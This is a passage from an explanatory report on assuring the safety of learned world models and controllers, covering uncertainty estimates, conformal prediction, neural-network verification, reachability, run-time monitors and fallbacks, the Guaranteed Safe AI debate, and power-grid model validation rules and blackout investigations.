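Developers often estimate both with an *ensemble*, which is several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Each copy $m$ predicts a value $\mu_m$ and the variance $\sigma_m^2$ of the randomness around it. For $M$ copies with an average prediction of $\bar\mu$, the total variance is:

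$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose five copies of a model predict that a line will reach 84%, 85%, 86%, 87% and 88% of its limit, and each estimates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from randomness. Randomness contributes 9 to the variance and disagreement between the copies contributes 2, so the overall standard deviation is 3.3 points. In an unusual storm, the copies might predict 70%, 80%, 86%, 92% and 102%. The average is still 86%, but disagreement now contributes 117 and the overall standard deviation rises to 11 points.

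Disagreement among the five copies is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak reassurance because they can share the same error. If all five learned from years of high inertia, they will make the same mistake on a low-inertia day, and the ensemble will show almost no uncertainty. A robot experiment by Or found that ensemble spread was a poorer detector than a simple prediction error, and Or also cautions that the spread is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

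### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Engineers check this by grouping past forecasts by probability and counting how often the event happened in each group. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 1 in 500 intervals ends in an overload, a model that always predicts a 0.2% chance is calibrated but never gives a warning.

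*Conformal prediction* adds an interval to each forecast, with a stated chance that the interval contains the true value. It works with any model and any pattern of errors. Engineers run the finished model on records it was not trained on and sort its absolute errors from smallest to largest. For $n$ errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width of the interval is the error at this rank:

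$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up". With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4 percentage points and the model predicts a line load of 88%, the interval runs from 84% to 92%.

The next forecast's error and the 99 calibration errors make 100 errors in total. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error, so the interval contains the true value.

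A stricter target needs more data. For a 99.5% target, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The utility would need at least 199 calibration errors for that target and at least 999 for a 99.9% target.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks requires the calibration errors and the new error to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from independent days with similar conditions are close to exchangeable. If the new error comes from a low-inertia day and the other 99 do not, it will probably be the largest of the 100, and the 95% target does not apply to that day.

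Errors within one rollout also fail the requirement, because they usually grow with each step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple remedy, dividing the permitted misses among the steps. For a ten-step rollout to stay inside its intervals 95% of the time, each step can miss 0.5% of the time, so the utility would need 199 calibration rollouts. A tighter method combines all the errors in a rollout into one weighted score, so each rollout counts as a single case.

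Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a utility makes 950 forecasts on calm days and 50 in storms. If the intervals contain the true value for 97% of the calm forecasts and 57% of the storm forecasts, the operator meets a 95% target overall but misses 43% of the storm cases, which matter most. Calibrating on storms separately fixes this, provided there are enough storms.

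The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. A utility that draws an unlucky set of 99 errors will get intervals that are too narrow. For nine in ten sets of this size, the true coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) will be between about 91% and 98%.

Intervals can be made wider for difficult forecasts and narrower for easy ones. Engineers train a second model to estimate the typical error $\sigma(x)$ in conditions $x$, divide each calibration error by that estimate, and choose $q$ from the ranked results as before. The interval for a new forecast then extends $q\,\sigma(x)$ on either side of it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses this method for planning in a latent world model. The overall guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, because calibration corrects its scale, but a poor model may still leave intervals too narrow during storms.

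### When the controller changes the conditions

A utility normally collects calibration errors while people or an older controller run the grid. Once a planner takes over, it chooses different actions, and the model may be less accurate for those. Planners also favour actions with over-optimistic predictions, so the model's errors on the chosen actions are unlikely to be exchangeable with the calibration errors.

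In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of a change of controller on a released world model that predicts image features of what a robot arm's camera will show next. They used 192 one-step movements from 15 recordings of a real arm picking, pushing and folding. To imitate the change, they made small movements more common in the calibration data and large movements more common in the test data. The model had larger errors on large movements.

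Intervals with a 90% target contained the true result 81.6% and 69.0% of the time at two weaker settings, and only 55.0% of the time at the strongest. The only change was how often each kind of movement occurred; the model and the robot's physical behaviour stayed the same.

The remedy is to give more weight to calibration errors from situations that will be common in use. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the weight is:

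$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{new}(s)}{d_{old}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{new}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{old}(a \mid s)}$$

$d$ is how often each controller reaches the state, and $\pi$ is how often it then chooses the action. Suppose drastic actions make up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of the actions in use, and nothing else differs. Each error from a drastic action then gets a weight of 5. The interval's half-width is a weighted percentile of the errors, with some weight reserved for the new case.

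Engineers rarely know these frequencies, but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs seen in use. The training uses only inputs, so they can do it before knowing whether the new predictions were right. In the robot experiment, weights learned this way raised coverage from 55.0% to 90.9%.

After the correction, a few heavily weighted errors dominated, so 500 calibration cases gave only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5, the figure rose to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. A cap makes the estimate steadier, but the calibration is then for conditions that differ from those the robot will meet.

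The experiment favoured the method because calibration and test cases came from the same 192 movements and the classifier received the one feature that determined the shift. The guarantee covers single steps, not whole rollouts, and requires that every situation in use had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Most importantly, the system must still respond to each action as it did before. Low inertia breaks this condition if the model's inputs omit inertia, because the same readings and action then lead to a different result, which reweighting old errors cannot correct for.

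*Adaptive* conformal prediction makes no such assumption. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) that changes the permitted miss rate after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.05 - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha$ by 0.0095, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel out when there are 19 successes for every miss, which is 95% coverage.

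This restores the long-run average miss rate however the data change. With these settings and a starting $\alpha$ of 0.05, the average miss rate after $T$ forecasts is within $96/T$ of the target. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point therefore takes 9,600 forecasts, or nearly a week at one forecast a minute. But the method responds to a miss only after it has happened, so it suits routine line loads, for which the control room gets constant feedback, much better than the loss of a power plant, when the first miss may cause a blackout.

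### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector of unfamiliar conditions gives each input a score, such as its distance from the training data, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The controller can then switch to a simpler method or pass the decision to an operator.

The method for setting a detector's threshold determines which kind of error engineers control. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold on familiar states so that the detector accepts at least a chosen share of them. This limits false alarms but leaves the rate of missed dangers unknown. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar states and checks the grid once a minute will raise about 72 false alarms a day. A threshold that allows one false alarm a week requires about 10,000 calibration readings and makes the detector less sensitive to real changes.

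To limit missed dangers, engineers have to calibrate the alarm on dangerous cases. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that can spill what it is handling. For each recorded spill, the researchers take the highest spill probability that the world model predicted at any point in its rollout. They set the alarm threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of spills. A 95% target requires at least 19 recorded spills. A laboratory can easily produce that many, but a utility cannot cause blackouts to collect equivalent data.

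A detector also has to measure the right quantities. If it measures distances between latent states, and the latent state does not represent inertia, a low-inertia day can look ordinary. A separate check on the list of running generators would detect the change at once. An engineer would have to know that the list matters, but would not need access to the model. As Or cautions about such monitors in general, the absence of an alarm does not certify that an action is safe.

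### Proving limits on a network's output

Neural-network verification checks a whole set of inputs rather than a sample. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value each unit can take.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

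If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the ranges puts $y$ between −0.5 and 1. This bound is valid but too wide, because the true range is 0 to 0.5. The verifier treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary separately, although both depend on $x$.

A more exact verifier splits the problem at $x = 0.5$. When $x$ is below 0.5, the second unit is off and $y = x$. When $x$ is above 0.5, both units are on and $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The network is linear in each part, so the verifier can compute the exact range of $y$. However, each unit that can be on or off may double the number of parts. A network with 300 such units could have up to $2^{300}$ parts, so practical tools use the quick, loose bounds to rule out most of them and split only where necessary.

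#### Aircraft and power grids

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues applied this approach to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a very large table of advice. Each network had 300 ReLU units, received readings such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chose among five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. They tested ten properties, such as how the network scores its options when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved most of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few. The violations are as valuable as the proofs because they show engineers which situations produce the wrong advice.

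Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019). Their neural networks classified the state of a grid as secure or insecure. They expressed each network as an optimisation problem with on-or-off variables, then calculated how far the grid's state could move before the classification changed. They tested networks for standard model grids with 9, 14 and 162 nodes. If the classification stays the same throughout a large region around an operating point, small meter errors cannot change it, but it may still be wrong throughout that region.

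In a second study, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and two co-authors examined neural networks that choose how much each power plant should generate. On grids of up to 300 nodes, the provable worst violation of a grid limit was up to ten times larger than the worst one found by sampling, which is direct evidence that sampled tests can miss a network's largest errors. The worst violations occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the grid would use reduced them.

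#### How large a model verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but what they can prove depends on the property being checked as well as the network. The 2025 benchmark collection for VNN-COMP, an annual verifier competition, included the 300-unit aircraft networks and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A verifier can sometimes handle a network that large because it only has to check small changes to one photograph. Checking every scene a vehicle's camera might record would be far harder, and nobody has precisely described that set of scenes.

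In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers to check usefully, though he gives no measurements of the size limit. Many grid models will be much smaller than a language model, but video world models can have billions of parameters. He also objects to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, but this makes an already difficult calculation harder.

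### Following a set through time

The aircraft proofs cover one instruction at a time and do not show that the aircraft stay apart. *Reachability analysis* extends the calculation over time. It starts with a set of possible states, applies the controller and the model to all of them, and uses the resulting set as the start of the next step:

$$Z_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(z, \pi(z), d) \;:\; z \in Z_k,\ d \in D \,\}$$

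Here $f$ is the model, $\pi$ is the controller, and $D$ is the set of possible disturbances. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe within the model for that number of steps. The sets tend to grow because each step adds some looseness and may stretch the set from the previous step, as with the rollout error bound.

For example, suppose a grid at 50 Hz loses a plant that supplied 2% of its power, and the model allows any inertia constant from 2 to 5 seconds. The frequency falls by 0.1 to 0.25 Hz per second, so after 3 seconds it must be between 49.25 and 49.7 Hz. It cannot reach 49 Hz in less than 4 seconds.

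Now suppose the model contains only the inertia value 5. The analysis proves that, in the model, the frequency stays above 49 Hz for almost 10 seconds, so a reserve that starts in 6 seconds is safe. The proof is correct, but on a day when inertia is 2, the real grid falls below 49 Hz after 4 seconds, before the reserve starts. A proof about a controller inside a world model applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model describes the grid accurately.

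Engineers can allow for error in the model by enlarging the reachable set at every step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* and *Pixels to Proofs* use conformal prediction to set the amount of enlargement. This gives a probability of safety based on measured errors, but the proof then depends on the exchangeability assumption. *Pixels to Proofs* supports that assumption by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starting points and goals, and by keeping the planner within a region of familiar latent states.

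A latent model adds another gap, because the requirement "no line above its limit" applies to the grid, while the analysis produces sets of latent states. The proof therefore needs a way to identify which latent states correspond to an overload. If this is done by a learned decoder or classifier, the proof also depends on its accuracy.

For larger systems, a verifier can use a *certificate* instead of following every path. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired operating point and positive elsewhere. If the verifier proves that the controller lowers this number by enough at every step, the system must approach the operating point. Finding such a function is hard, so engineers can train a neural network to propose one and then use the verifier to prove that it meets these conditions. Nora Ammann's programme thesis for *Safeguarded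 AI*, published in May 2026, supports this approach because a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable".

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such proofs a condition for using powerful AI in dangerous settings. The design requires a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The paper also calls the mathematical description a world model, though it need not be learned. This world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

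Their main argument is that tests alone cannot establish safety in new conditions. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports using theory, but bridge engineers could also check their theory against decades of measurements of steel, wind and traffic.

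Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be true but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that equipment rated for 50 degrees is safe. She adds that monitors should compare the model with incoming measurements and transfer control to a trusted backup if the two are inconsistent.

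In the grid example, an engineer who is unsure of the inertia can use a range from 1 to 6 seconds, which almost certainly includes the true value. But at 1 second the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 2 seconds, so no controller with a 6-second reserve passes. A range wide enough to include the true value may therefore be too wide for any useful system to pass. The utility can narrow the range for inertia by counting the generators that are running, but nobody has comparable information about pedestrians or a spreading fire.

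A critic commenting on Ammann's reply called the claim that useful cautious models are feasible "risible" and argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But a proof with stated assumptions is still useful, and a monitor can check whether those assumptions currently hold. The critic's second argument works better as an objection to the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on the approach, agreed that the word is a misnomer if the method is one of several layers of protection.

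The proposal doesn't always require a proof about the learned model itself. A co-author of the original paper accepts in the same discussion that verifying a transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. Instead, the AI would submit each plan with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program called a gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the plan. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead aims for a learned world model that builds a symbolic summary of itself for a verifier to analyse, but this is a research programme rather than a finished system.

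#### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas has moved away from physical infrastructure. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as balancing an energy grid.

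In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected many of the planned AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. It later made cybersecurity its priority and dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects could continue. Ammann's thesis gives a further reason: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

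According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the current call opened on 4 September 2026 and is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build. Energy and transport are still among the possible later uses. Verified software could protect a control room from intruders, but the programme is unlikely to deliver a proven AI grid controller soon.

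### A simpler controller that takes over

With independent protection, safety does not depend on the learned model being right. A learned controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a monitor switches to a simple fallback controller when the system gets too close to a limit. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. The monitor and fallback can be small enough to verify fully, even if nobody can verify the learned controller.

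The switching logic has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state that the action could produce before the next check, using a simple, cautious model.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over now, while it still can.

Consider a train travelling at 20 metres per second towards a red signal. The monitor is designed on the assumption that the emergency brakes take 2 seconds to act and then slow the train by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, even on wet rails. The train covers 40 metres during the delay and 250 metres while braking, or 290 metres in total. The monitor checks once a second, and the train covers another 20 metres between checks at its present speed. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if the signal is less than 310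 metres away, whatever the learned controller predicted.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. Engineers therefore usually require a larger safety margin for the return than for the takeover, and sometimes an operator's approval.

#### The safe state has to be reachable

A stationary train is usually safe, so the fallback only has to stop the train. Other systems have no equivalent safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and switching off a hospital's power supply is not safe. On a grid, disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but may start a cascading failure.

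The fallback must also act in time. In the low-inertia example, the 6-second reserve arrives 2 seconds too late even if the monitor triggers it as soon as the frequency starts to fall. After a loss of 2%, the reserve arrives in time only if the inertia constant is at least 3 seconds. The protection therefore has to block, before any loss occurs, schedules that would take the inertia constant below 3 seconds, unless a faster reserve is ready.

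A physical interlock, such as a relay that disconnects a transformer above a fixed temperature, does not use a forecast, so forecast errors cannot stop it from working. But it responds only to the temperature it measures, and only once that temperature reaches the limit. Disconnecting the transformer protects it but may leave customers without power.

#### The cost of needless interventions

A cautious monitor will often intervene when nothing is wrong. If the rails are dry and the train can slow by 1.2 metres per second every second, it can safely continue without braking until the signal is 227 metres away. Between 310 and 227 metres, the monitor applies the brakes unnecessarily.

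Assuming dry rails would avoid this drawback, but on wet rails the train might then begin its emergency stop 83 metres too late and pass the red signal at about 42 km/h. A better solution is to measure the grip of the rails and adjust the threshold to match, provided the measurement is reliable enough.

Even when a monitor rarely overrides a controller needlessly, most of its interventions can be needless. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes about 526,000 a year. If the monitor needlessly overrides 1 in 1,000 of them, it will do so more than 500 times a year. If it also intervenes in five real emergencies that year, fewer than 1% of its interventions will be necessary, and operators may be tempted to switch it off. Shadow operation is an easy way to count these interventions before the system has any authority.

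A *safety filter* reduces the disruption by changing the proposed action as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Let $b$ be the margin between a line's load and its limit. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies:

$$b_{next} \ge 0.8\,b_{now}$$

If a line is at 80% of its limit, the margin is 20 points. The next margin must be at least 16 points, so the load can rise to at most 84%. If it does, it can rise to 87.2% at the following step. The load can approach the limit but never cross it, as long as some permitted action satisfies the rule at every step. If the learned controller's action would add 30 megawatts, raising the load by 6 points, the filter limits the increase to 20 megawatts. The filter relies on an estimate of how much each megawatt raises the line's load, so an error in that estimate can still cause an overload. Adding a fixed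 allowance for the error makes the filter safer but more restrictive.

#### What makes protection independent

Protection is much less valuable if it can fail for the same reason as the controller. Some safety filters for robots predict danger from the learned world model's own latent state. They are a useful extra layer of protection because they can catch a bad choice by the planner. However, they cannot detect an obstacle that has disappeared from the latent state, so they are poorly suited to be the last layer.

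Sharing a sensor causes the same problem as sharing a model. If the controller and its protection both rely on one meter that reads low once in 10,000 uses, together they cannot be more reliable than that meter. The protection should have its own sensors, computer and power supply, and updates to the learned model should not be able to change it. Functional-safety standards, covered in a later section, set targets for how often such equipment may fail.

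Because the protective software is small, engineers can verify it with methods that would fail on the learned controller. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a helicopter. For the train, a formal proof could establish that the software always applies the brakes at the calculated distance, but the railway would still have to measure on the track whether wet rails provide the assumed grip.

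## Requirements for electric power systems

Grid operators already approve models they cannot inspect. Wind, solar and battery plants connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers often protect their designs by supplying the model of an inverter as an encrypted file that an operator can run but not inspect. The operator accepts the model if it responds well to a set of test disturbances and agrees with measurements of real equipment. Much of this practice dates from a blackout in 1996, when the models were wrong even though engineers could inspect them.

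### The outage of August 10, 1996

At 15:42 that day, a heavily loaded power line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 megawatts it had been carrying shifted to other lines, loading some of them to 115% of their thermal rating. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and faulty protection equipment began to disconnect 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power then began swinging back and forth across the region about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the main link to California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator did. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

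In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt replayed the outage in a simulator. They worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the region's transmission grid. With the standard models that western utilities used for planning, the simulated swings died away and the grid stayed up.

Engineers describe such swings by their frequency $f$ and damping ratio $\zeta$. The size of a swing after $t$ seconds is:

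$$A(t) = A_0\,e^{-\sigma t}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{2\pi f \zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

Swings shrink when the damping ratio is positive and grow when it is negative. Just before the break-up, the recorded swings had a frequency of 0.217 Hz and a damping ratio of −7.62%, so they doubled in size every 6.7 seconds.

| | Recorded | Standard models | Corrected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping before the break-up | −7.62% | Positive (swings died away) | −6.35% |
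| Voltage | Declined | No decline | Declined |
| Drop in frequency after McNary | Full size | 60% of the recorded drop | Close match |
| Direct-current link to southern California | Power swung | Constant power | Power swung |

Kosterev and his co-authors made five corrections:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current link with one that included its controls.
2. They added the automatic system that tells power plants to raise output after a loss, which such studies normally left out.
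3. They removed the immediate response of large steam plants to falling frequency, because real boilers can take minutes to respond.
4. They added the voltage controls of plants along the lower Columbia River.
5. They changed the model of customers' demand to include electric motors, which drive air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

Four of the five concerned control systems and how plants used them. The equations for generators and lines had not been the main problem. The standard models, like the learned grid model that never represented inertia, left out things that had seldom mattered before.

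The fifth correction is weaker evidence than the others. The researchers introduced it because the simulation still showed too much damping, so the good match comes partly from fitting the model to the event it was supposed to explain. Even with this correction, the simulated swings took 8.3 seconds to double. Kosterev (2013) later warned in *System Model Validation* that engineers can tune a demand model to reproduce past events accurately, but that it predicts future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

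After the outage, the regional reliability council required baseline performance tests at western power plants, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Engineers used the results to check the plants' models. The tests have to be repeated because the grid keeps changing. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how models drift from the real system as new generators and new kinds of demand appear, and how small discrepancies in individual parts add up.

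### How Texas accepts an encrypted model

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has one of the most detailed published procedures for inverter models. It uses two kinds of model. A *positive-sequence* model treats the three phases of the grid as balanced and ignores the detailed shape of the voltage wave, so it is fast enough to simulate all of Texas. An *electromagnetic transient* (EMT) model calculates the wave itself in steps of a few millionths of a second. As inverters became more common, ERCOT began to require EMT models from many plants (ERCOT, 2018). Every EMT model it received was customised, so it could not approve a standard model once and reuse it.

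Rose (2023), in *NERC Inverter-Based Resource (IBR) Webinar Series*, describes ERCOT's four checks for inverter models. *Hardware benchmarks* compare the model with a real inverter to check that its structure is correct. *Parameter verification* compares the model's settings with those at the plant. *Model quality tests* check that the model performs well and that its versions for different simulation programs agree. *Disturbance benchmarks* compare the model with recordings of real events.

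For the quality tests, engineers connect the model to a simple simulated grid and disturb it. The disturbances below come from *Model Validation based on Events* (Cheng, 2024). The right-hand column gives the response an engineer would normally expect.

| Disturbance | Expected response |
|---|---|
| None | Output stays constant |
| Voltage rises or falls by 3% | The plant counteracts the change |
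| Frequency rises by 0.3 Hz | The plant lowers its output |
| Frequency falls by 0.3 Hz | The plant raises its output if it has spare capacity, and holds it steady if not |
| Voltage briefly goes very high or very low | The plant stays connected and recovers |
| The surrounding grid becomes weaker | The controls remain stable |
| The phase angle of the voltage jumps (EMT model only) | The plant stays connected |

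Engineers measure the grid's strength at a plant's connection point by the *short-circuit ratio*, which is the power a short circuit there would draw divided by the plant's rated power. If a short circuit would draw 600 megavolt-amperes and the plant is rated at 200, the ratio is 3. Losing a nearby line might lower it to 2.5. Inverters often become unstable at low ratios because their own output then changes the voltage they follow.

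ERCOT's *DWG Procedure Manual* (2026), approved in July, devotes nearly 30 pages to the guideline for these tests. ESIG's *EMT Model Testing Intake* (2025), from an industry group that studies how new kinds of plant connect to the grid, reports that one widely used set of requirements elsewhere grew from a few basic checks in the late 2000s to about 50 tests in 2025. It also notes that a full study of the plant in its surrounding grid is usually the final test of whether performance is acceptable.

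A model can pass the quality tests and still misrepresent the plant. If the same manufacturer wrote the positive-sequence and EMT versions, both may contain the same mistake and produce matching results. The hardware benchmark is therefore essential, and *Review of Dynamic Model Requirements* (Rose, 2021) lists it as mandatory for EMT models of inverter-based plants. Cheng points out that the benchmark tests a type of hardware rather than a particular site. Settings at a site can differ from those in the laboratory, so ERCOT also asks for evidence that the site's settings match the model.

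ERCOT requires plant owners to repeat the parameter check periodically and after certain events. *Model Verification* (Rose, 2022) describes rules that required the owner of a new plant to verify the model within 30 days of final approval and again 12 to 24 months later. All owners had to repeat the check at least every ten years and within 30 days of any change in settings that affected the model. After such a change, they also had to supply an updated model and a new quality test report.

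### Order 901 and the current American standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before NERC can enforce them in the United States. In Order No. 901, issued in October 2023, FERC told NERC to write new standards for inverters, covering data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance. One reason was that some plants cut their output or disconnect during a disturbance because of how their owners configured them.

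In February 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) accepted the standards on data and models. The three most relevant here divide the work as follows:

- **MOD-032-2** sets out the data and models that equipment owners must supply for planning. They may use models from a standard library or write their own.
- **MOD-026-2** requires owners to verify and validate the model of each plant. Owners of larger inverter-based plants must also supply an EMT model.
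- **MOD-033-3** requires planners to compare the model of the whole system with its real behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady operation and during a disturbance.

NERC defines *model validation* as comparing simulation results with measurements, which is close to the usual meaning. It defines *model verification* as a review of documents, not a mathematical proof, to confirm that a model's structure and parameters represent the equipment's design and settings.

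FERC had approved all the standards for performance during disturbances by July 2025, according to *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* from Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives November 4, 2026 as the deadline for filing the planning standards, and its *FERC Order No. 901 Summary of Milestone 3* (2025) gives January 1, 2030 as the deadline for full implementation of all the standards. ERCOT expects few changes to its own procedure, which it describes as well aligned with MOD-026-2.

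The main dispute over MOD-026-2 concerned older plants. The standard excuses an owner from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators, including ERCOT, objected that planners would then have to obtain a model themselves, without access to the plant or knowledge of its design. They also argued that the exemption would give manufacturers less reason to maintain their models. NERC replied that without the manufacturer's help, an owner could build an accurate model only by deliberately stressing the plant, which could endanger the grid. It added that planners could use a generic model with parameters from similar plants.

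FERC kept the exemption but requires owners to document that support has ended. This is a practical compromise, but generic models are least reliable for plants that behave unusually, and those are the plants planners most need to know about.

### Events that the models missed

On August 16, 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. In a 2017 report, NERC traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that had miscalculated the grid's frequency. A short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected at once, although the real frequency had barely moved from 60 Hz. Positive-sequence models could not have predicted this because they don't represent the shape of the wave.

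Similar losses continued after engineers understood that case. On June 4, 2022, several solar plants and some conventional generators near Odessa, Texas, dropped out together, a loss of 2,555 megawatts according to NERC's *Quick Reference Guide*. NERC later analysed ten major events in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* concludes from recent events and NERC's analysis that models of such plants often do not match how the plants perform. It adds that an inverter can disconnect because of a configuration setting, without any physical stress. If the model omits that setting, only a check of the plant or a recording of a real disturbance can reveal the omission, because tests of the model will not show it.

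The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 showed how much such recordings matter. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and the disconnection of generators. These are faults in equipment and operation, but the investigation depended on data and models.

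According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout because there were too few phasor measurement units. These instruments record voltages and currents many times a second, with precise time stamps. Without them, engineers lack the measurements they need to check a simulation of such oscillations, whether they built the model by hand or trained it on data.

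Operators run simulations a day ahead and in real time to plan for voltage problems and oscillations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) concludes that these simulations are useful only if the models are accurate and operators rerun them when conditions change. A generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it, which left the number of scheduled plants that could control voltage at its lowest of 2025. Even an accurate model would have produced wrong results for that day if it had still used the previous day's schedule.

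### Learned models of the grid

Researchers have tried using learned models mainly to calculate power flows, judge whether the grid will stay stable, and advise operators. The main attraction is speed. Operators would like to know the consequences of losing any one or two lines, and a grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 ways to lose one and 499,500 ways to lose two.

#### Power flows

In *Fast Power System Security Analysis with Guided Dropout* (2018), Donnot and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated power flows with one line out of service. The network could then estimate the flows with two lines out, without further training. This is useful because no developer can simulate every pair of line outages for every pattern of demand.

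A harder task is *optimal power flow*, which means finding the cheapest way to meet demand without exceeding any limit on the grid. Piloto and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a network called CANOS to do this. In tests on model grids with up to 10,000 nodes, it came within 1% of the lowest possible cost in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds.

Cost is a poor measure of safety. The optimum is the cheapest schedule that respects every limit, so any cheaper schedule must break at least one. If a neural network's schedule costs 0.5% less than the optimum, its cost error is small, but it still breaks a limit. Engineers therefore need to report the largest violation separately. Venzke et al. found that testing a sample of cases can miss this violation.

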